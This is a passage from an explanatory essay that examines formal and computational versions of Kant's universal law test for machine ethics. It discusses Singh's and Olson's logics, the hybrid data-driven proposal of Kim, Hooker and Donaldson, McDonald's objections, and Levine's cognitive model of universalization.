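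| The law adds something to the plain logic | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| An obligation for one person is an obligation for everyone | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Obligations never contradict each other | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| A duty to do both A and B is the same as a duty to do A and a duty to do B | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| Acts that are impossible to universalize are prohibited | Fails | Fails | Passes |
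| The system judges maxims, not just acts | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| The system can prohibit acts that rely on conventions, such as false promising | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| The system can prohibit natural acts, such as murder | Fails | Fails | Passes |

The score of eight against two makes the gap look larger than it is. The plain logic fails the first test by definition, because passing requires a law that adds something to that logic. Two of the other tests overlap, since Singh proves that the rule about doing both A and B already makes contradictory obligations impossible. Kroy's rule was bound to fail the test about maxims because the rule applies to acts.

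The tests identify real requirements. Killing, for example, is a hard case for Kant's test. In the case of a mother who kills her crying child to get some sleep, Singh answers that anyone who wants to sleep also wants to be alive, and that under a universal law her own mother might have killed her. A programmer would have to supply both claims.

Singh also used the tests to guide development, checking the formalization against them while writing it. This is a sensible way to build the system, but it makes the final score weak evidence of how the system would do on requirements it was not built to meet. None of the eight tests requires the system to permit anything, so they could easily miss an axiom that prohibits too much. Pairs of similar maxims, one that should pass and one that should fail, would be a better check, especially if somebody else wrote them.

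### From situations to maxims

Singh says in the abstract of a Harvard thesis on the same system that it can judge an action "given minimal factual background". The list of facts is short, but someone has to turn the situation into a maxim before the prover can start. Singh imagines a complete "ethics engine" in which one parser translates real situations into logic, the Kantian test judges them, and another parser turns the verdict into instructions, but only the test exists so far.

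Singh gives the example of a military drone that must decide whether to bomb a weapons factory beside a hospital, knowing that shrapnel will probably hit civilians. The parser might produce the maxim of bombing a factory next to a hospital in wartime to end the war quickly. To produce this maxim, it has to include the hospital, leave out the colour of the factory, and identify the drone's goal as ending the war, not just destroying the factory. A different choice could change the verdict, even if nobody is tailoring the maxim on purpose. Singh suggests that future systems might use rules of thumb for which circumstances matter morally, or learn from data how to write maxims.

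An example about marriage shows how much background knowledge the parser would need. Suppose a man wants to marry another man and spend his life with him. Some critics of Kant worry that his maxim fails the test if its circumstance is simply that he is a man, since sexual reproduction would stop if all men married men. Kantians often reply that the right circumstance is that he loves the other man, and that everyone could follow that maxim. Choosing the second version requires knowing that people generally marry for love and not just because of their partner's gender.

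## Can the contradiction be derived from causation and agency?

Olson's Formula of the Universal Law Logic, like Singh's system, starts from a maxim that someone has already written. It was released as a preprint in April 2026, without peer review. Many machine ethicists give their programs moral axioms such as "do not harm" and "help others". Olson objects that these axioms leave out the agent's purpose, and that the approach works only if people can list all their moral intuitions in advance. Olson's only moral axiom is Kant's test. The other rules concern willing and acting, and the facts supplied for each case are meant to be non-moral.

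Singh had to define an effective maxim as one whose goal comes about exactly when the agent wills the maxim, but Olson gives no such definition. A maxim typically fails because an agent who wills it along with its universal law ends up willing both that her act causes her purpose and that it doesn't.

### Operators and rules

The logic has four main operators:

- Does(a, x) means that agent a does action x.
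- Causes(φ, ψ) means that φ is a cause of ψ.
- Wills(a, φ) means that a wills φ.
- For(φ, ψ) means doing φ for the purpose ψ.

A maxim is a For formula, which links an act to its purpose. Karli's maxim of making Jan a false promise to get travel money is For(Does(Karli, falsePromise(Jan)), HasTravelMoney(Karli)). "Permissible", "impermissible" and "obligatory" apply to these formulas, never to an act alone. A murderer and a surgeon may both cut Jan with a knife, but their purposes differ, so their maxims can get different verdicts. If everyone cut willing patients to save their lives, cutting would still save lives, so the surgeon's maxim passes.

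The rules for rational agents are numbered R1 to R6, and the three published proofs use all but R1. In those proofs they do the following work:

- R2 keeps the will consistent. An agent who wills that something is not so does not also will that it is.
- R3 extends the will to consequences. An agent who wills something also wills what follows from it, given the facts.
- R4 covers what must be true for an agent to will anything at all. The version used in the proofs, R4′, requires her to be alive.
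- R5 and R6 spell out what acting for a purpose involves. The agent does the act and takes it to be a cause of her purpose.

The causal requirement comes from Korsgaard, who reads Kant as holding that to will an end is to regard oneself as its cause. Someone can wish for money while doing nothing, but to will it she must think of herself as starting a chain of events that ends with her having it. Karli's maxim therefore depends on the practical advice that a person who wants cash should make a false promise, and this advice would be false if everyone followed it.

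R3 is a strong rule. Someone who takes a pill for her hay fever, knowing it will make her sleepy, would normally say that she wants the cure and puts up with the sleepiness, but under R3 she wills both. The rule makes more sense inside Kant's test, where the agent has to imagine creating a whole world and then living in it.

### From one agent's maxim to a law

The logic writes the replacement of names with variables as σ = {Karli ↦ a₁, Jan ↦ a₂}. Karli's maxim then becomes the law:

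∀a₁ (Wills(a₁, HasTravelMoney(a₁)) → ∃a₂ Does(a₁, falsePromise(a₂)))

Under the law, everyone who has Karli's purpose does what she does, including people who could pay for the trip out of their savings. This fits Korsgaard's instruction to imagine the act as the standard procedure for achieving the purpose.

Jan becomes "some agent" here but "any agent" in the murder case. There, Karli wants to be hired over Jan, so Jan appears in the purpose as well as the act, and the law must be that people murder the very rivals they want to beat. If the law were only that every ambitious candidate murders somebody, Karli might survive, and the proof would fail.

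### The test

To test her maxim M, an agent a wills its universal law UL(M), wills M in the same world, and checks whether a contradiction follows. Given a consistent set of facts Γ, M is permissible exactly when no contradiction follows from Γ together with Wills(a, UL(M)) ∧ Wills(a, M).

Kleingeld (2017), in *Contradiction and Kant's Formula of Universal Law*, argues that Kant's wording requires this two-part structure. Kant tells people to act only on a maxim that they can *simultaneously* will as a universal law, but most commentators drop the adverb when they summarize him. Kleingeld takes it to mean that a person must be able to will the maxim as her own principle and as a law for everyone at the same time. On this reading, a contradiction is willing A and also willing not-A. Olson's formula has the same two parts, although the surrounding explanation follows Korsgaard.

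If the test works as Kleingeld describes, a bad maxim should fail because its two parts conflict. One can check this by removing each part in turn and seeing whether the contradiction remains.

### The false promise, line by line

The proof uses three supplied premises about Karli's world:

- B1: Somebody besides Karli wills to have travel money.
- B2: A promise to repay causes the promiser to get travel money only if the other person believes it.
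- B3: People believe promises to repay only if nobody makes a false one.

Olson calls B1 a strong assumption and defends it by saying that Karli can never be certain that nobody else shares her aim. That uncertainty is a poor reason to add B1 as a fact, but B1 is obviously true in this case.

The proof then goes as follows:

1. Karli wills the universal law, that everyone who wills to have travel money makes a false promise to someone.
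2. By B1 there is such a person, so somebody makes a false promise. By R3, Karli wills this too.
3. By B3, nobody then believes promises to repay. Karli wills this.
4. By B2, promising to repay then gets nobody travel money. Karli wills this as well.
5. A false promise is a kind of promise. Karli therefore wills that her false promise to Jan does *not* cause her to have travel money, and by R2 she does not will that it does.
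6. Karli also wills her own maxim. By R6 and R3, she wills that her false promise *does* cause her to have travel money.
7. Lines 5 and 6 contradict each other, so the maxim is impermissible.

This looks like the practical contradiction that Korsgaard describes, but B3 is much stronger than the argument needs. It implies that nobody believes any promise to repay if one person anywhere makes a false one, and Karli is about to make a false one herself.

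### Removing the universal law

The following argument is not in Olson's paper. It is a check of the published rules and premises, and it leaves out both the universal law and B1:

1. Karli wills her maxim of making Jan a false promise to get travel money.
2. Acting for a purpose includes acting. By R5 and R3, Karli wills that she makes Jan a false promise.
3. By B3 and R3, she wills that nobody believes promises to repay.
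4. By B2 and R3, she wills that her false promise does not cause her to have travel money.
5. By R6 and R3, she wills that it does.
6. By R2, this is a contradiction.

The maxim is therefore contradictory before anyone universalizes it. The full test still gives the right verdict because adding the universal law cannot remove the contradiction, but the law does not help produce the contradiction.

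Kant would not accept this way of reaching the verdict, since he finds no contradiction in the liar's maxim on its own. Korsgaard warns that a contradiction in the universalized maxim does not prove that the maxim itself is contradictory. If immoral conduct were itself contradictory, she says, the moral law would be *analytic*, or true by virtue of its concepts alone, which Kant denies.

B3 also makes honest borrowers' maxims impermissible. Suppose the facts include a false promise that Tom made last year. Then by B3 nobody believes promises to repay, and by B2 nobody gets travel money by making one. Anna wants money for a trip and sincerely promises to repay Jan. By R6 she wills that her promise gets her the money, and by R3 she wills that it doesn't. Tom's false promise therefore makes her maxim impermissible.

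The obvious correction is to assume that trust ends only when lying is general. B3 would then be that people believe promises to repay only if *not everyone* who wills to have travel money makes false ones. Singh's premise about trust already has this form, since belief ends only when everyone utters the falsehood. Korsgaard sets the limit somewhere in between, saying that people believe promises only if they are "normally true".

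With the corrected premise, Karli's maxim is consistent on its own, because the other traveller in B1 may still be honest and Jan can believe Karli's lie. The contradiction returns only when Karli also wills the universal law, because then everyone who wants travel money lies and nobody believes her. But the corrected premise is almost the same as the one about lenders' disbelief that a programmer had to add to the plain consistency test. Somebody still has to predict the collapse of trust before the logic can derive a practical contradiction from it.

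### Murder and never helping

In the murder case, Karli plans to kill Jan to be hired over her and hold the job securely. The proof depends on the premise that murdering a rival gets a person a secure job only if nobody murders that person. It also depends on the premise that somebody else wills to be hired over Karli. Under the universal law, this person murders Karli, so killing Jan does not get Karli the secure job she wills to get by it.

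At the crucial step, Olson writes that Karli is murdered "or karli cannot be certain that this will not happen", but only an actual murder triggers the premise about secure jobs. The formulas also leave out time, which matters if Jan is the only other candidate, because the proof then has Jan murder Karli even though Karli has murdered Jan. A third ambitious candidate would solve this problem.

Korsgaard suggests another forecast for the same case. If murder became the usual way to get a job, the best candidates would often lose, so employers would change how they hire, perhaps by keeping candidates' names secret. Karli would then be alive but would not know whom to kill. A programmer who entered this forecast would get the same verdict, even though the predicted world is entirely different.

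In the last case, Karli never helps anyone so that she has time for leisure. One premise of the proof is that nobody stays alive without someone else's help. Olson supports it by pointing out that infants need feeding and sick people need doctors. The other premise is that everyone wants leisure, so under the universal law nobody helps anybody, and Karli wills a world in which she is not alive. But an agent has to be alive to will anything (R4′), so Karli also wills that she is alive (R3).

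If we remove each part of the test in turn, using the premises and the rules that the proofs rely on, we get these results:

| Case | Maxim alone | Universal law alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| False promise, B3 as published | Contradiction | None | Contradiction |
| False promise, B3 corrected | None | None | Contradiction |
| Murder | None | None | Contradiction |
| Never helping | None | Contradiction | Contradiction |

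In the never-helping case, the contradiction depends on universalization, because Karli can refuse to help people while others keep helping her. Her maxim adds nothing to the contradiction, because she must be alive to will the universal law, and the law already implies that she isn't. This is roughly what one would expect if the trouble with the law is that no rational agent could will it, whatever her own plans.

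The first column also helps separate mistaken acts from immoral ones. Suppose a man dances to make it rain, and the facts include that dancing does not cause rain. By R6 he wills that his dance causes rain, and by R3 he wills that it doesn't. The test therefore classifies his dance as morally impermissible, although he is only mistaken. A program could avoid this by testing the maxim alone first, then counting a contradiction as a moral failure only if it appears when the universal law is added. This would classify the rain dance as merely futile, but with B3 as published, it would classify the false promise the same way.

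### Perfect and imperfect duties

Both systems can prohibit maxims, but Olson's also sorts the duties that result. It looks at what the agent is contradicting herself about.

If an agent wills both that her act causes her purpose and that it doesn't, she has a contradiction in conception. This gives her a *perfect duty* to avoid the act for that purpose as fully as possible. False promising and murder are examples. If she instead contradicts a fact that anyone must will in order to will anything, such as being alive, she has a contradiction in the will. This gives her an *imperfect duty* to adopt the necessary end and to refrain from the act sometimes and to some extent. Never helping others is an example of such an act.

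One obvious fact can change how a case is sorted. If we add the premise that nobody who is murdered stays alive, murder also produces a contradiction in the will, because under the universal law somebody murders Karli, so she wills her own death. The definitions are not mutually exclusive, and they do not determine which kind of duty takes priority.

The never-helping case can move in the other direction, from imperfect to perfect duty. Olson explains that refusing to help stops being an effective way to get leisure because Karli is not alive to enjoy it. If we add the premise that refusing to help gets a person leisure only if she is alive, Karli contradicts herself about whether her act causes her purpose. She would then have a perfect duty by the published definition. Kant classed the duty to help as imperfect because he thought humanity could survive without mutual help, but the proof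 depends on a premise that denies this.

The classification matters most for murder. *A Contradiction of the Right Kind* (Kleingeld 2019) describes killing for convenience as one of the most important difficulties for the Formula of Universal Law, because the usual two tests find only a contradiction in the will. Korsgaard points out this would make the prohibition the wrong kind of duty, since the law may enforce a ban on murder but cannot force anyone to hold an end. Olson acknowledges that philosophers disagree about how to classify murder. The proof makes the prohibition a perfect duty by including secure possession in Karli's purpose, as Korsgaard did, so killing for revenge remains a problem.

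### A duty to help, for the sake of leisure

The logic defines obligation through prohibition. It is obligatory to do φ for purpose ψ if it is impermissible to omit φ for purpose ψ:

Obl(For(φ, ψ)) = Imp(For(¬φ, ψ))

The purpose stays the same on both sides. Since Karli may not refuse to help everyone for the sake of leisure, the corollary is:

Obl(For(∃x Does(Karli, help(x)), LeisureTime(Karli)))

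Olson reads this as "karli must help some agent(s)", but the formula requires her to help someone *in order to have leisure time*. That is a strange duty, particularly in a logic designed to get agents to do the right thing for the right reasons. It may also be impossible to fulfil rationally. Helping usually takes up leisure time, and if it is given as a fact that helping does not produce any, Karli cannot consistently will that it does, so she would be obliged to act on a maxim that the test forbids.

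The corollary does capture the latitude of an imperfect duty. The opposite of helping nobody is helping at least one person, so the formula leaves open whom Karli helps and how often. But a ban on refusing to help for one particular purpose does not establish a general duty to help, because she may refuse for another.

Suppose Karli never helps anyone because she wants to complete her stamp collection. Under the universal law, everyone who wants to complete a stamp collection refuses to help. Most people don't want to complete one, so someone can still help Karli, she stays alive, and the maxim passes. The leisure proof succeeded only because everyone wants leisure. Olson left circumstances out of maxims to prevent tailoring, but a user can tailor the purpose just as easily.

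### What the default does

Under a last rule, any maxim that the system cannot prove permissible is impermissible by default. This is called *negation as failure*, because failing to prove a statement counts as establishing its opposite.

The default gives no protection against missing facts, though it sounds cautious. If we delete B2 and B3, no contradiction follows from the false promise, so the rule for permissibility makes it permissible and the default never applies. In the published proofs, the default only turns a contradiction into a prohibition. A maxim that leads to a contradiction is not provably permissible, so the default makes it impermissible.

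The default could produce contradictory verdicts in a program that treated an unfinished search as a failed proof, since no program can always establish that a set of premises is consistent. Suppose the program ran out of time while testing whether Karli may take a walk in order to relax, and again while testing whether she may skip the walk in order to relax. It would judge both maxims impermissible. By the definition of obligation, the second verdict would make the walk obligatory, even though the first forbids it. The program would need a third answer, "undecided", for unfinished searches.

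### Compared with earlier systems

Olson claims two main advances over Singh. The first is that the logic expresses effectiveness as a causal relation and derives contradictions from general principles of willing. The second is that it distinguishes the two kinds of contradiction and the two kinds of duty. The causal relation is an improvement. If Karli's aunt would have paid for the trip anyway, the lie is ineffective under Singh's definition because the goal comes about without it. A causal logic can still represent that the money Karli received came from the lie. The advantage in sorting duties is weaker, for the reasons above.

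Singh's system has the practical advantage of running in a theorem prover. An automated search for the smallest set of premises that produces the contradiction would have shown that the false-promise proof does not need the universal law.

Lindner and Bentzen (2018) had already used causation to formalize Kant's rule against treating people merely as means. In *A Formalization of Kant's Second Formulation of the Categorical Imperative*, they model which people an action causally affects and which goals it serves. Their stricter versions cover direct effects on oneself or others, and a wider version maximizes the number of people treated as ends. They report that the method fails on one of Kant's own cases. Olson objects that their verdicts rest on an informal and subjective notion of how people are affected, but plans to explore similar causal models.

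Olson wants to add quantifiers such as "few" and "most", because promising survives occasional violations. These would allow a better B3, which lets people believe promises as long as most are true. Olson also concedes in the preprint that choosing the right description for a maxim probably still takes moral judgment, so the logic may reduce the moral intuition people have to supply without removing the need for it.

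## Can the facts be learned from data while the test stays logical?

Singh and Olson both entered by hand the fact that people stop believing lies once everyone lies. Kim, Hooker and Donaldson (2021), in *Taking Principles Seriously*, want to get such facts from data. They write ethical principles in quantified modal logic, which combines "all" and "some" with operators such as "possibly". For each rule a machine might follow, the logic yields a statement about the world that must be true if the rule is ethical. Machine learning, surveys or other observations then determine whether that statement is true.

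They propose this as a hybrid approach to *value alignment*, the attempt to give AI systems human values. The approach has three principles: an agent's reasons must still hold if everyone acts on them, acts must maximize utility, and nobody may interfere with other people's ethical plans without their informed consent. Only the first, which they call the generalization principle, involves universalization.

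### Why the principle can't come from the data too

"Human values" can mean what people prefer or what ethics requires. A machine can learn people's preferences by watching them. Kim and colleagues argue that it can't learn ethics this way, because no description of what people do implies what they ought to do. If few people are honest, it doesn't follow that dishonesty is ethical. A programmer could add the premise that machines ought to copy people, but would then have to justify copying people who cheat and discriminate.

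Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned to talk by imitating Twitter users and soon repeated racist remarks. In *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles*, Kim, Donaldson and Hooker (2019) contrast Tay with a robotic wheelchair that learned from pedestrians to keep to the right. The wheelchair learned good behaviour because its pedestrians were polite; on a crowded New York street it might have learned to jostle. Designers can choose polite pedestrians for it to imitate only if they already know what good behaviour is. Training on professional ethicists' opinions doesn't help much either. Kim and colleagues cite studies in which ethicists were as easily biased as anyone else.

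Opinions can still matter as facts. In some places drivers pull out of a side street without waiting for a gap, and other drivers make room for them. Elsewhere nobody expects this and it causes accidents. A machine needs to know the local custom to predict whether pulling out is dangerous, but people's approval doesn't by itself make the move right.

### The principle in symbols

Kim and colleagues evaluate *action plans*, which are rules of the form "if these reasons apply, do this". They write a plan as C(a) ⇒ₐ A(a), where a is the agent, C is the list of reasons and A is the act. The arrow means that a regards C as justifying A, not that C logically implies A. An action plan is much like a maxim, except that any purpose has to appear among the reasons.

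The plan is *generalizable* if and only if:

◇ₐ P( ∀x (C(x) ⇒ₓ A(x)) ∧ C(a) ∧ A(a) )

From the inside out, the formula has these parts:

- ∀x (C(x) ⇒ₓ A(x)) means that everyone has the same plan.
- C(a) ∧ A(a) means that a's reasons still apply and a does the act.
- P means that all of this is physically possible.
- ◇ₐ means that a can rationally believe it, or in other words that rationality doesn't require a to deny it.

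The agent must be able to rationally believe that everyone could have her plan while her reasons still applied and she acted on them. Kim and colleagues derive this requirement from the idea that reasons don't depend on who has them. If my reasons justify an act for me, they justify it for anyone to whom they apply, so I can't consistently rely on other people not acting on them.

The belief operator makes the verdict depend on what the agent has reason to think rather than on what would actually happen. Hooker makes this explicit in *Declarative Ethics for AI Systems* (in *Integrating Reasoning Systems for Trustworthy AI*, edited by Nerode and Liu, 2024), where the operator means that a belief is rational "given available evidence". In Hooker and Kim's *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics* (2018), the agent is the human programmer, not the machine, and the programmer may only give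 the machine rules that a person could ethically put there.

### Stealing a watch

Suppose a man sees watches on open display in a shop and steals one. He has two reasons. C₁ is that he would like to have an item on display, and C₂ is that he can get away with stealing it. A₁ is that he steals it. His plan is:

(C₁(a) ∧ C₂(a)) ⇒ₐ A₁(a)

The plan refers to an item and not to a watch, because he would have taken a bracelet for the same reasons. Putting the plan into the principle gives what Kim and colleagues call a *test proposition*:

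◇ₐ P( ∀x (C₁(x) ∧ C₂(x) ⇒ₓ A₁(x)) ∧ C₁(a) ∧ C₂(a) ∧ A₁(a) )

It means that the thief can rationally believe it possible for everyone to steal for these reasons while he still wants the item, can still get away with stealing it, and does steal it. Kim and colleagues judge this false because the shop would install security measures, so he could no longer get away with stealing (C₂). The theft is therefore unethical.

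| Statement | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| The thief acts because he wants the item and can get away with stealing it | The description of the act |
| A plan is ethical only if its reasons could still apply when everyone acts on them | The principle |
| The theft is ethical only if its test proposition is true | Putting the plan into the principle |
| Shops would respond to universal theft with security measures | The world |
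| The thief could not get past those measures | The world |
| The theft is unethical | The principle and the facts together |

The facts about security serve as premises, like the claims about trust in the theorem provers, but a programmer doesn't have to assert them. Kim and colleagues suggest instead asking shop owners how they would react if theft were widespread.

### How general the reasons must be

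A survey of shop owners can't supply the description of the act, and a small change to that description can reverse the verdict. Hooker and Kim imagine an ambulance driver who uses his siren because he is late for a meeting with his boss, the traffic is heavy, and he can get away with it. The plan passes the test because these exact circumstances are rare, so hardly anything would change if every ambulance driver in them did the same.

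Hooker and Kim reply that this is probably not his real plan. If he would also use the siren when he was late to pick up his children, his reason is that being on time is important, and the meeting is only an example. They require a plan to be as general as possible while still describing the agent's reasoning correctly. The more general plan fails because the city would crack down if all ambulance drivers used their sirens whenever they were in a hurry.

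This requirement is a better defence against tailoring than leaving circumstances out, as Olson does. A driver with a patient on board can keep the patient in his plan, because he wouldn't use the siren without one. But applying it means knowing what the agent would do in situations that haven't come up. A programmer can ask herself that about a rule she is writing. The question is harder to answer for a neural network, although Kim and colleagues suggest that one could extract approximate rules from the network and test those.

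### What counts as possible

The published formula is weaker than the argument about the watch. It requires only that universal theft and a successful theft be *physically* possible together, and shopkeepers could fail to install locks without violating any law of physics. Even sensible shopkeepers need time to install them, so the thief could still succeed before they do. He can rationally believe all this, so the test proposition is true and the theft passes.

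Kim and colleagues rely on this weak sense of "possible" in another example, in which a pedestrian runs in front of a car while a second car follows closely behind. They hold that braking doesn't violate the second driver's autonomy, because it is possible that it won't cause a crash, "even if this is improbable". By the same standard, it is possible, though improbable, that shops would leave their watches on open display while everyone stole them.

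Their prose version of the watch argument differs from the formula: the thief can't rationally believe that he *would* get away with it if everyone stole. Whether he would is the right question, and one could repair the formula by replacing "it is possible that" with a conditional: a can rationally believe that if everyone had this plan, a's reasons would still apply.

Even then, someone has to set the probability below which a belief is irrational. Suppose a forecast gives a 30% chance that drivers would still make way for ambulances if all of them used their sirens on every trip. The plan fails if the threshold is 50% and passes if it is 5%. The paper gives no threshold, and a learning system that outputs probabilities can't supply one. The operator also permits more when people know less. A programmer with no evidence about how shops react isn't required to deny that they would do nothing,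 so her rule for stealing passes. Missing facts led to permission in the theorem provers as well.

### Learning about a world that nobody has observed

The repaired test requires a forecast of what would happen if everyone had the plan, but the data come from a world in which most people don't have it. In Kim and colleagues' second ambulance example, for instance, the plan is to use siren and lights whenever they would get the ambulance to its destination sooner, emergency or not. The plan is unethical if most drivers would ignore sirens once every ambulance used them on every trip.

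Suppose a program learns from traffic cameras that 95% of drivers pull over when they hear a siren. It will predict the same for an ambulance whose crew is using the siren to get to lunch, since other drivers can't tell the difference. That prediction is correct today, but it would be wrong if all ambulance crews did this, because drivers pull over only because they believe a siren usually means an emergency. The program has learned what drivers do but not why, so its predictions don't account for how the habit depends on the behavior of other ambulance crews. Economists call this problem the Lucas critique, after Robert Lucas, who argued in 1976 that patterns in past data may not hold when a change of policy gives people reason to behave differently.

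Comparing places helps to some extent. Suppose ambulances use their sirens on 40% of trips in one town and 80% in another, and 95% of drivers pull over in the first town and 85% in the second. A straight line through these points predicts that 80% would pull over if ambulances used sirens on every trip. The siren would still save time, so the plan would pass the test. But if drivers ignore sirens altogether once ambulances use them on 90% of trips, the prediction is wrong, and nobody could tell from the two towns' data.

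Causal inference gives a more general version of the point. Let x be "everyone has the plan" and y be "the siren still works". Without assumptions about how x affects y, observed frequencies limit the probability of y, if someone brought x about, only to this range:

P(x and y) ≤ P(y | do(x)) ≤ 1 − P(x and not y)

If x has never happened, both observed probabilities are zero, and the range runs from 0 to 1. More data from the present world wouldn't narrow it. Ang Li, writing in the same Nerode and Liu volume as Hooker, notes that causal quantities often can't be estimated from the available data and reviews ways to calculate bounds on them. Such bounds become informative only when the data cover the relevant conditions or someone adds assumptions that connect those conditions to the ones the data cover.

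Asking the shop owners avoids part of this problem, because the question is about the imagined world, not today's. But then the owners make the forecast and the machine only collects it. The owners know their own shops well but may know less about what the police, insurers and rival shops would do, and people don't always react as they say they will. Someone also has to word the question, and "if theft were widespread" doesn't mean the same as "if everyone who could get away with it stole".

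Present data are most reliable when a regularity doesn't depend on how many people do the act. Kim and colleagues say that physics settles the braking example and that there is little point in asking drivers for their opinions. A car's stopping distance on a given road is the same whether one driver brakes for pedestrians or all of them do. Trust in promises, respect for sirens and open displays in shops do depend on numbers, because they exist only while most people refrain from abusing them. The generalization principle is most useful in these cases.

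A learner can do better if it is given a theory of why people behave as they do, for example that drivers pull over only if they think an emergency is likely enough. Data can then help estimate how likely it must be. The theory is still a premise, but people can check it against observations, which is better than just asserting that trust would collapse.

### McDonald's objections

The philosopher Fritz McDonald (2022), in *AI, alignment, and the categorical imperative*, doubts that machines can do what the proposal requires. He argues that a machine would need a conception of belief and rationality to judge what is rational to believe, and would have to understand an agent's psychology to identify the agent's reasons. It would also need enough imagination to conceive of a world where everyone steals watches, which goes far beyond recognizing patterns. He adds in a footnote that neural networks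 are brittle and can fail badly on certain inputs.

The design answers part of this objection. The machine's own rules contain no beliefs, and in Hooker's version a separate system evaluates the test propositions offline. A self-driving car therefore doesn't need a concept of belief, but whatever evaluates the propositions still has to judge what the evidence supports. The point about imagination is dated, because McDonald was writing months before the release of ChatGPT and current language models readily describe a world of universal theft. Their descriptions may not be accurate, though, and brittleness matters a great deal here because the universalized world is unlike anything in the training data.

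Better forecasts wouldn't help with McDonald's complaint that the generalization principle tests only for contradictions in conception. A plan never to help others passes, because its reasons would still apply if everyone adopted it, and the formula has no term for what an agent can *will*. Kim and colleagues could try to forbid it with their utility principle, but then universalization would play no part in the verdict. The generalization principle also forbids harmless plans, such as shopping at seven to avoid the crowd.

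McDonald also presents two cases meant to satisfy all three principles and still be wrong. In "Lock", the buyer of a self-driving car agrees that it will keep him locked in unless he is on his way to do whatever most benefits the greatest number of people. In "Veer", everyone agrees that when a crash seems inevitable, a car may swerve into pedestrians if there are fewer of them than people inside. Everyone could accept these terms, the terms are assumed to maximize utility, and everyone has consented. McDonald thinks both arrangements use people merely as means, and that Kant's second formulation, the Formula of Humanity, would rule them out.

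The authors can reply that they present each of their three principles only as a necessary condition for ethical conduct, so a plan can satisfy all three and still be wrong. That reply saves the theory, but a car programmed with only these principles would still swerve. They could also deny that a clause in a sales contract amounts to informed consent, but they would then have to explain what does. McDonald's own remedy raises a similar problem. He concedes that it isn't obvious how a computer could recognize a person, or tell using someone from merely using them. He also doubts that the facts and values in such concepts can be separated as cleanly as the hybrid approach requires.

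McDonald's remaining objection is Powers's worry that generalizations with exceptions call for a nonmonotonic logic. The authors don't appear to have answered McDonald by name, but Hooker's 2024 paper addresses exceptions, which he says people often ask about. He replies that the principle judges an act together with its reasons, so any special circumstances go into C. The test proposition only has to state the conclusion of the reasoning that nonmonotonic logic describes.

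This works for exceptions somebody has thought of. A rule for ambulances can mention patients, and a rule for borrowers can mention state guarantees. The learning system has to handle exceptions to factual generalizations, such as shops that would never install cameras, and statistical methods handle exceptions better than strict logic does. But if the programmer leaves out a circumstance that matters, the system will test the wrong plan, however good its data are.

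### Nobody seems to have built it

As of October 2026, no one appears to have published an implementation of the proposal or a test of it on data. Kim and colleagues left the engineering aside, but they said that the part of a system that makes ethical decisions would have to consist of explicit rules, and that generating test propositions from those rules automatically would be fairly straightforward. Hooker's 2024 paper adds that one could collect the propositions into a test set and check them for logical consistency as well as truth, but it reports no results.

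More recent papers address related problems. Sanwoolu's *Kantian Deontology for AI* (2025) proposes that transformers, the neural networks behind today's language models, could write maxims that include the morally important circumstances, which the Formula of Universal Law would then test. This would automate the description of the act, whereas Kim and colleagues wanted to automate the collection of facts. Like their proposal, Sanwoolu's is conceptual. *Incoherent by Design?* (2026) reports experiments that put moral questions to language models, including Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and translate the answers into modal logic to look for conflicts. One scenario concerns whether to tell a mother the truth about her husband's death. The logical tools are similar, but the experiments test whether a model's answers are consistent with each other, not whether a plan would still work if everyone adopted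 it.

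## How does the cognitive model turn a forecast into a moral judgment?

Kim and colleagues' test needs a forecast of the universalized world and a cutoff for what is rational to believe about it, but they supply neither. The 2020 model by Levine and colleagues also needs a forecast, but instead of applying a cutoff, it converts the forecast into the probability that a person will call the act acceptable. A low probability means that few people would approve of the act, not that it is wrong.

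### The shape of U(n)

The forecast is the curve U(n), and Levine and colleagues distinguish three kinds of social problem by its shape.

In a *threshold problem*, a few people can do the act harmlessly, but everyone suffers if many do it. The curve stays level or rises a little at first, falls within a middle range called the harm threshold, and then stays low. In the fishery, once the fish are gone, another new hook does no further damage.

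In an *aggregation problem*, such as littering or armed robbery, every extra act does about the same amount of harm, so the curve falls steadily. In a *coordination problem*, things go best when everyone does the same thing. If n is the number of people who drive on the left, the roads are safe when n is zero or equal to the total number of drivers, and dangerous in between.

Levine and colleagues concentrate on threshold problems because universalization differs most clearly from a simple concern for consequences in these cases. One robbery leaves somebody worse off, so U(1) < U(0), and we can condemn it without imagining what would happen if everyone robbed. When only one person uses the new hook, U(1) ≥ U(0), so anyone who thinks using it is wrong needs some other reason.

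### Everyone acting, or everyone free to act

To universalize an act, the model needs a value for n, and the dentist example shows why n can't simply be the whole population. Suppose a town has 1,000 residents, five of whom would like to be dentists. Let the town's utility be 0 with no dentists, 0.5 with five, and −1 if all 1,000 residents become dentists and nobody grows food. These numbers are invented, but any plausible ones would have the same order. Becoming a dentist is wrong if the model compares U(0) with U(1,000), but it is fine, and even a good idea, if the model compares U(0) with U(5), because the town is better off with five dentists than with none.

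Levine and colleagues therefore universalize the moral freedom to act rather than the act itself, so they set n to nᵢ, the number of interested parties.

In an earlier conference abstract, *What if everybody did that?*, Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues instead considered what would happen if everyone "similarly situated" did the act. This helps with dentistry only if the situation includes wanting to be a dentist. Otherwise every school-leaver with good grades is in much the same situation as a future dentist, and if they all became dentists, the town would have far too many.

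Counting interested parties requires knowing why people refrain. If two fishermen don't use the new hook, one who would like to use it but worries about the fish is an interested party, while one who simply enjoys fishing slowly is not. The model also treats the number of interested parties, nᵢ, as fixed. In a real fishery, some people might start wanting the hook after seeing a neighbour's catch, and others might give it up as fish became scarce.

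### The equation

The model is:

P(acceptable) = 1 / (1 + exp(τ(U(0) − U(nᵢ)) + β))

The symbols mean the following:

- P(acceptable) is the probability that a person judges the act acceptable.
- U(0) is how well things go if nobody does the act.
- U(nᵢ) is how well things go if all the interested parties do it.
- τ (tau) is how strongly the difference between these two utilities affects the judgment.
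- β (beta) is a bias towards approving or disapproving.
- exp(x) is the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power x.

The formula is a logistic function, an S-shaped curve that always lies between 0 and 1. If the two worlds are equally good, the utilities cancel and only β matters. People then approve half the time if β is 0, 73% of the time if it is −1, and 27% of the time if it is 1. Levine and colleagues call τ the "temperature", which is a little confusing because a higher temperature usually makes choices more random, but here a higher τ makes judgments follow the utilities more closely.

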